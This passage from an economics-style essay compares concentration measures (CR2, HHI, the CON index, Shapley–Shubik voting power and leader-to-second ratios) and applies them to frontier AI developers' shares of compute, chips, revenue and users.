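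The bigger problem is that a measure that predicts prices well, such as the combined share of the top two firms (CR2), can rise for a reason that makes a local takeoff less likely. Kwoka suggested that two large firms can coordinate to keep prices up, and that a large third firm makes this harder, so a strong second firm is bad for buyers. In a takeoff, a strong second developer is one of the main things that could stop the leader from getting far ahead. If DeepMind gained share from SpaceXAI while OpenAI's stayed the same, CR2 would rise and OpenAI's lead over DeepMind would shrink.

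The choice of measure matters even when measures of concentration rise and fall together. Two measures can have a correlation of 0.95 with each other while one has a correlation of 0.3 with margins and the other has none. Kwoka's *Does the Choice of Concentration Ratio Really Matter?* (1979) found that the two-firm and four-firm ratios had a correlation of 0.98, yet the two-firm ratio was clearly better at predicting margins. Even the two-firm ratio added little, because factors such as growth and capital costs accounted for 16.2 percent of the variation in margins without it and 17.5 percent with it.

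### A measure for the power of states

Political scientists face a similar problem when they describe how power is divided among countries. In 1973 James Lee Ray and J. David Singer proposed an index of concentration for this purpose, usually called CON:

CON = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)],

where N is the number of states. The sum of squares is the HHI as a fraction. Subtracting 1/N, the lowest value it can take, and dividing by the largest possible difference makes the index run from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete dominance, however many states there are.

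For the five developers, the HHI is 0.2219 and 1/N is 0.2, so CON is √(0.0219/0.8), or about 0.17. CON is 0.40 for industry A and 0 for industry B. In *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, Taagepera and Ray (1977) compared a system of any size to a two-member system with the same CON, in which the larger member has a share of (1 + CON)/2. By this conversion, industry A is like a pair split 70 to 30, and the five developers are like a pair split 58 to 42.

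CON ranks A and B correctly, but critics object that it confuses the number of powers with the inequality among them. The confusion is visible if the formula is written in terms of the coefficient of variation:

CON = V/√(N − 1).

For a given inequality V, CON is lower when there are more states. Taagepera and Ray illustrate this with two isolated continents, each with one country that holds all the power. CON is 1 on each. If the continents come into contact and form a single system, CON falls, while the Gini coefficient, which measures only inequality, stays the same. With five countries on each continent, CON falls from 1 to 0.67. Similarly, adding five Chinese developers with the same amounts of compute as the five American developers would lower CON from 0.17 to 0.11, though inequality would be no lower.

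CON also depends heavily on which small members one counts. Taagepera and Ray ask whether an index for the car industry should include workshops that make five specialty cars a year. Including them hardly changes the HHI. But if five developers with almost no compute joined the list, CON would rise from 0.17 to 0.37 even though no compute had moved between developers (calculated). CON is a poor choice for the AI industry because nearly anyone can train a small model, so the number of developers depends on whom the person compiling the list chooses to include.

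One remedy is to report the number of developers and the inequality among them separately. *Inequality foundations of concentration measures* (Bajo Rubio and Salas del Mármol, 1999) showed that a change in any Hannah–Kay index can be split into these two parts. The numbers equivalent of 4.5 for the five developers is 5 multiplied by an inequality factor of 0.90, and the 3.05 for industry A is 5 multiplied by 0.61.

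### When a majority decides

All the measures so far change gradually as shares change. Voting power can jump, because going from 49 to 51 percent of the votes can take someone from having no power to having all of it. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised an index for this situation in 1954. They imagined voters joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the pivotal voter is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's power is the fraction of orders in which that voter is pivotal.

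If three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent, no one has a majority but any two together do. The second to join a coalition is always pivotal, so each shareholder has a third of the power, including the one with 2 percent. The index gives the leader in industry A all the power and its four rivals none, while each firm in industry B has a third. This measure separates the two industries more sharply than any of the others.

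If decisions required a majority of the five developers' combined compute, OpenAI and DeepMind would each have 30 percent of the power, and Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI would each have 13 percent (calculated). SpaceXAI would have as much power as Anthropic with about half the compute, because each would need at least two partners to form a majority. These shares are sensitive to the compute estimates. If DeepMind's compute is at the bottom of its interval, OpenAI and DeepMind together fall just short of a majority while OpenAI and Anthropic have one, so Anthropic's power rises to 30 percent and DeepMind's drops to 13 percent.

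Some systems give special power to whoever controls a majority of the compute. The digital currency Bitcoin, for example, accepts the version of its records with the most computation behind it, so anyone who controlled more than half of the network's computing power could rewrite recent payments. AI development has no comparable rule. A developer with 51 percent of the world's compute has more than all its rivals combined, but it could do almost nothing that it couldn't do with 49 percent. The comparison with its rivals' combined total would also be meaningful only if they pooled their chips perfectly.

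A large share could also matter by leaving rivals with too few chips to compete, but that limit would be an absolute amount of compute, not a percentage. SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was the smallest of the five, yet at a third of peak speed it could do as much arithmetic as GPT-4.5's training run in about 11 days. A run ten times as large would take it about three and a half months. A small share becomes more of a handicap as training runs grow, but developers don't drop out at any particular percentage. A capability threshold does produce a sudden jump, and the important number there is how long the leader stays alone past it.

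Majorities do decide matters in the institutions around AI developers, such as company boards and legislatures. If the American government could direct the five largest American chip owners, which hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute on Epoch AI's figures, it would have total power on the Shapley–Shubik index. But its control would come from law and enforcement, and would be much the same if the five companies owned 45 percent.

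### A leader in what?

Like the HHI, all these measures have the weakness that someone must decide what to count and who is eligible. The ratio of first to second needs no market total, but which developer ranks second depends on the quantity counted. The ratios below use figures for compute, chips, revenue and users from the end of 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

| Quantity | Leader | Second | Ratio |
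|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used, end of 2025 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 1.1 |
| AI chips owned, end of 2025 | Google | Microsoft | 1.4 |
| Booked revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Weekly users of AI assistants, autumn 2026, if 60 percent of Gemini's monthly users are weekly users | OpenAI | Google | 2.0 |

The four rows have three different leaders. Within a row, the order can depend on how one company is counted. Leaving out Anthropic's cloud sales changes the order for revenue, and counting all of Google's running chips as DeepMind's changes it for compute.

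Kaplow (2015), in *Market Definition, Market Power*, argues that defining a market is unnecessary and even counterproductive, and calls tests based on share thresholds "incoherent as a matter of empirics and policy". His objection applies to a threshold like the one in Melnik, Shy and Stenbacka's formula. Most competition agencies are less critical of using shares. The International Competition Network (2018), an association of competition authorities, advises them to start with shares and then examine at least how easily rivals can enter or expand, because that affects how long market power will last.

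The economist Jorge Padilla argues in *Dominance in Motion* that in industries driven by innovation, market share shows who is ahead but not how hard the leader has to work to stay there. He proposes looking at the leader's effort to innovate. By that standard, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic looks secure, given OpenAI's losses and the share of Anthropic's revenue that goes to computing power for research. One would expect spending on that scale from companies that think a rival could overtake them, but also from a company trying to get so far ahead that no rival could. The test is therefore more informative about how secure a lead is now than about what its holder plans to do with it.
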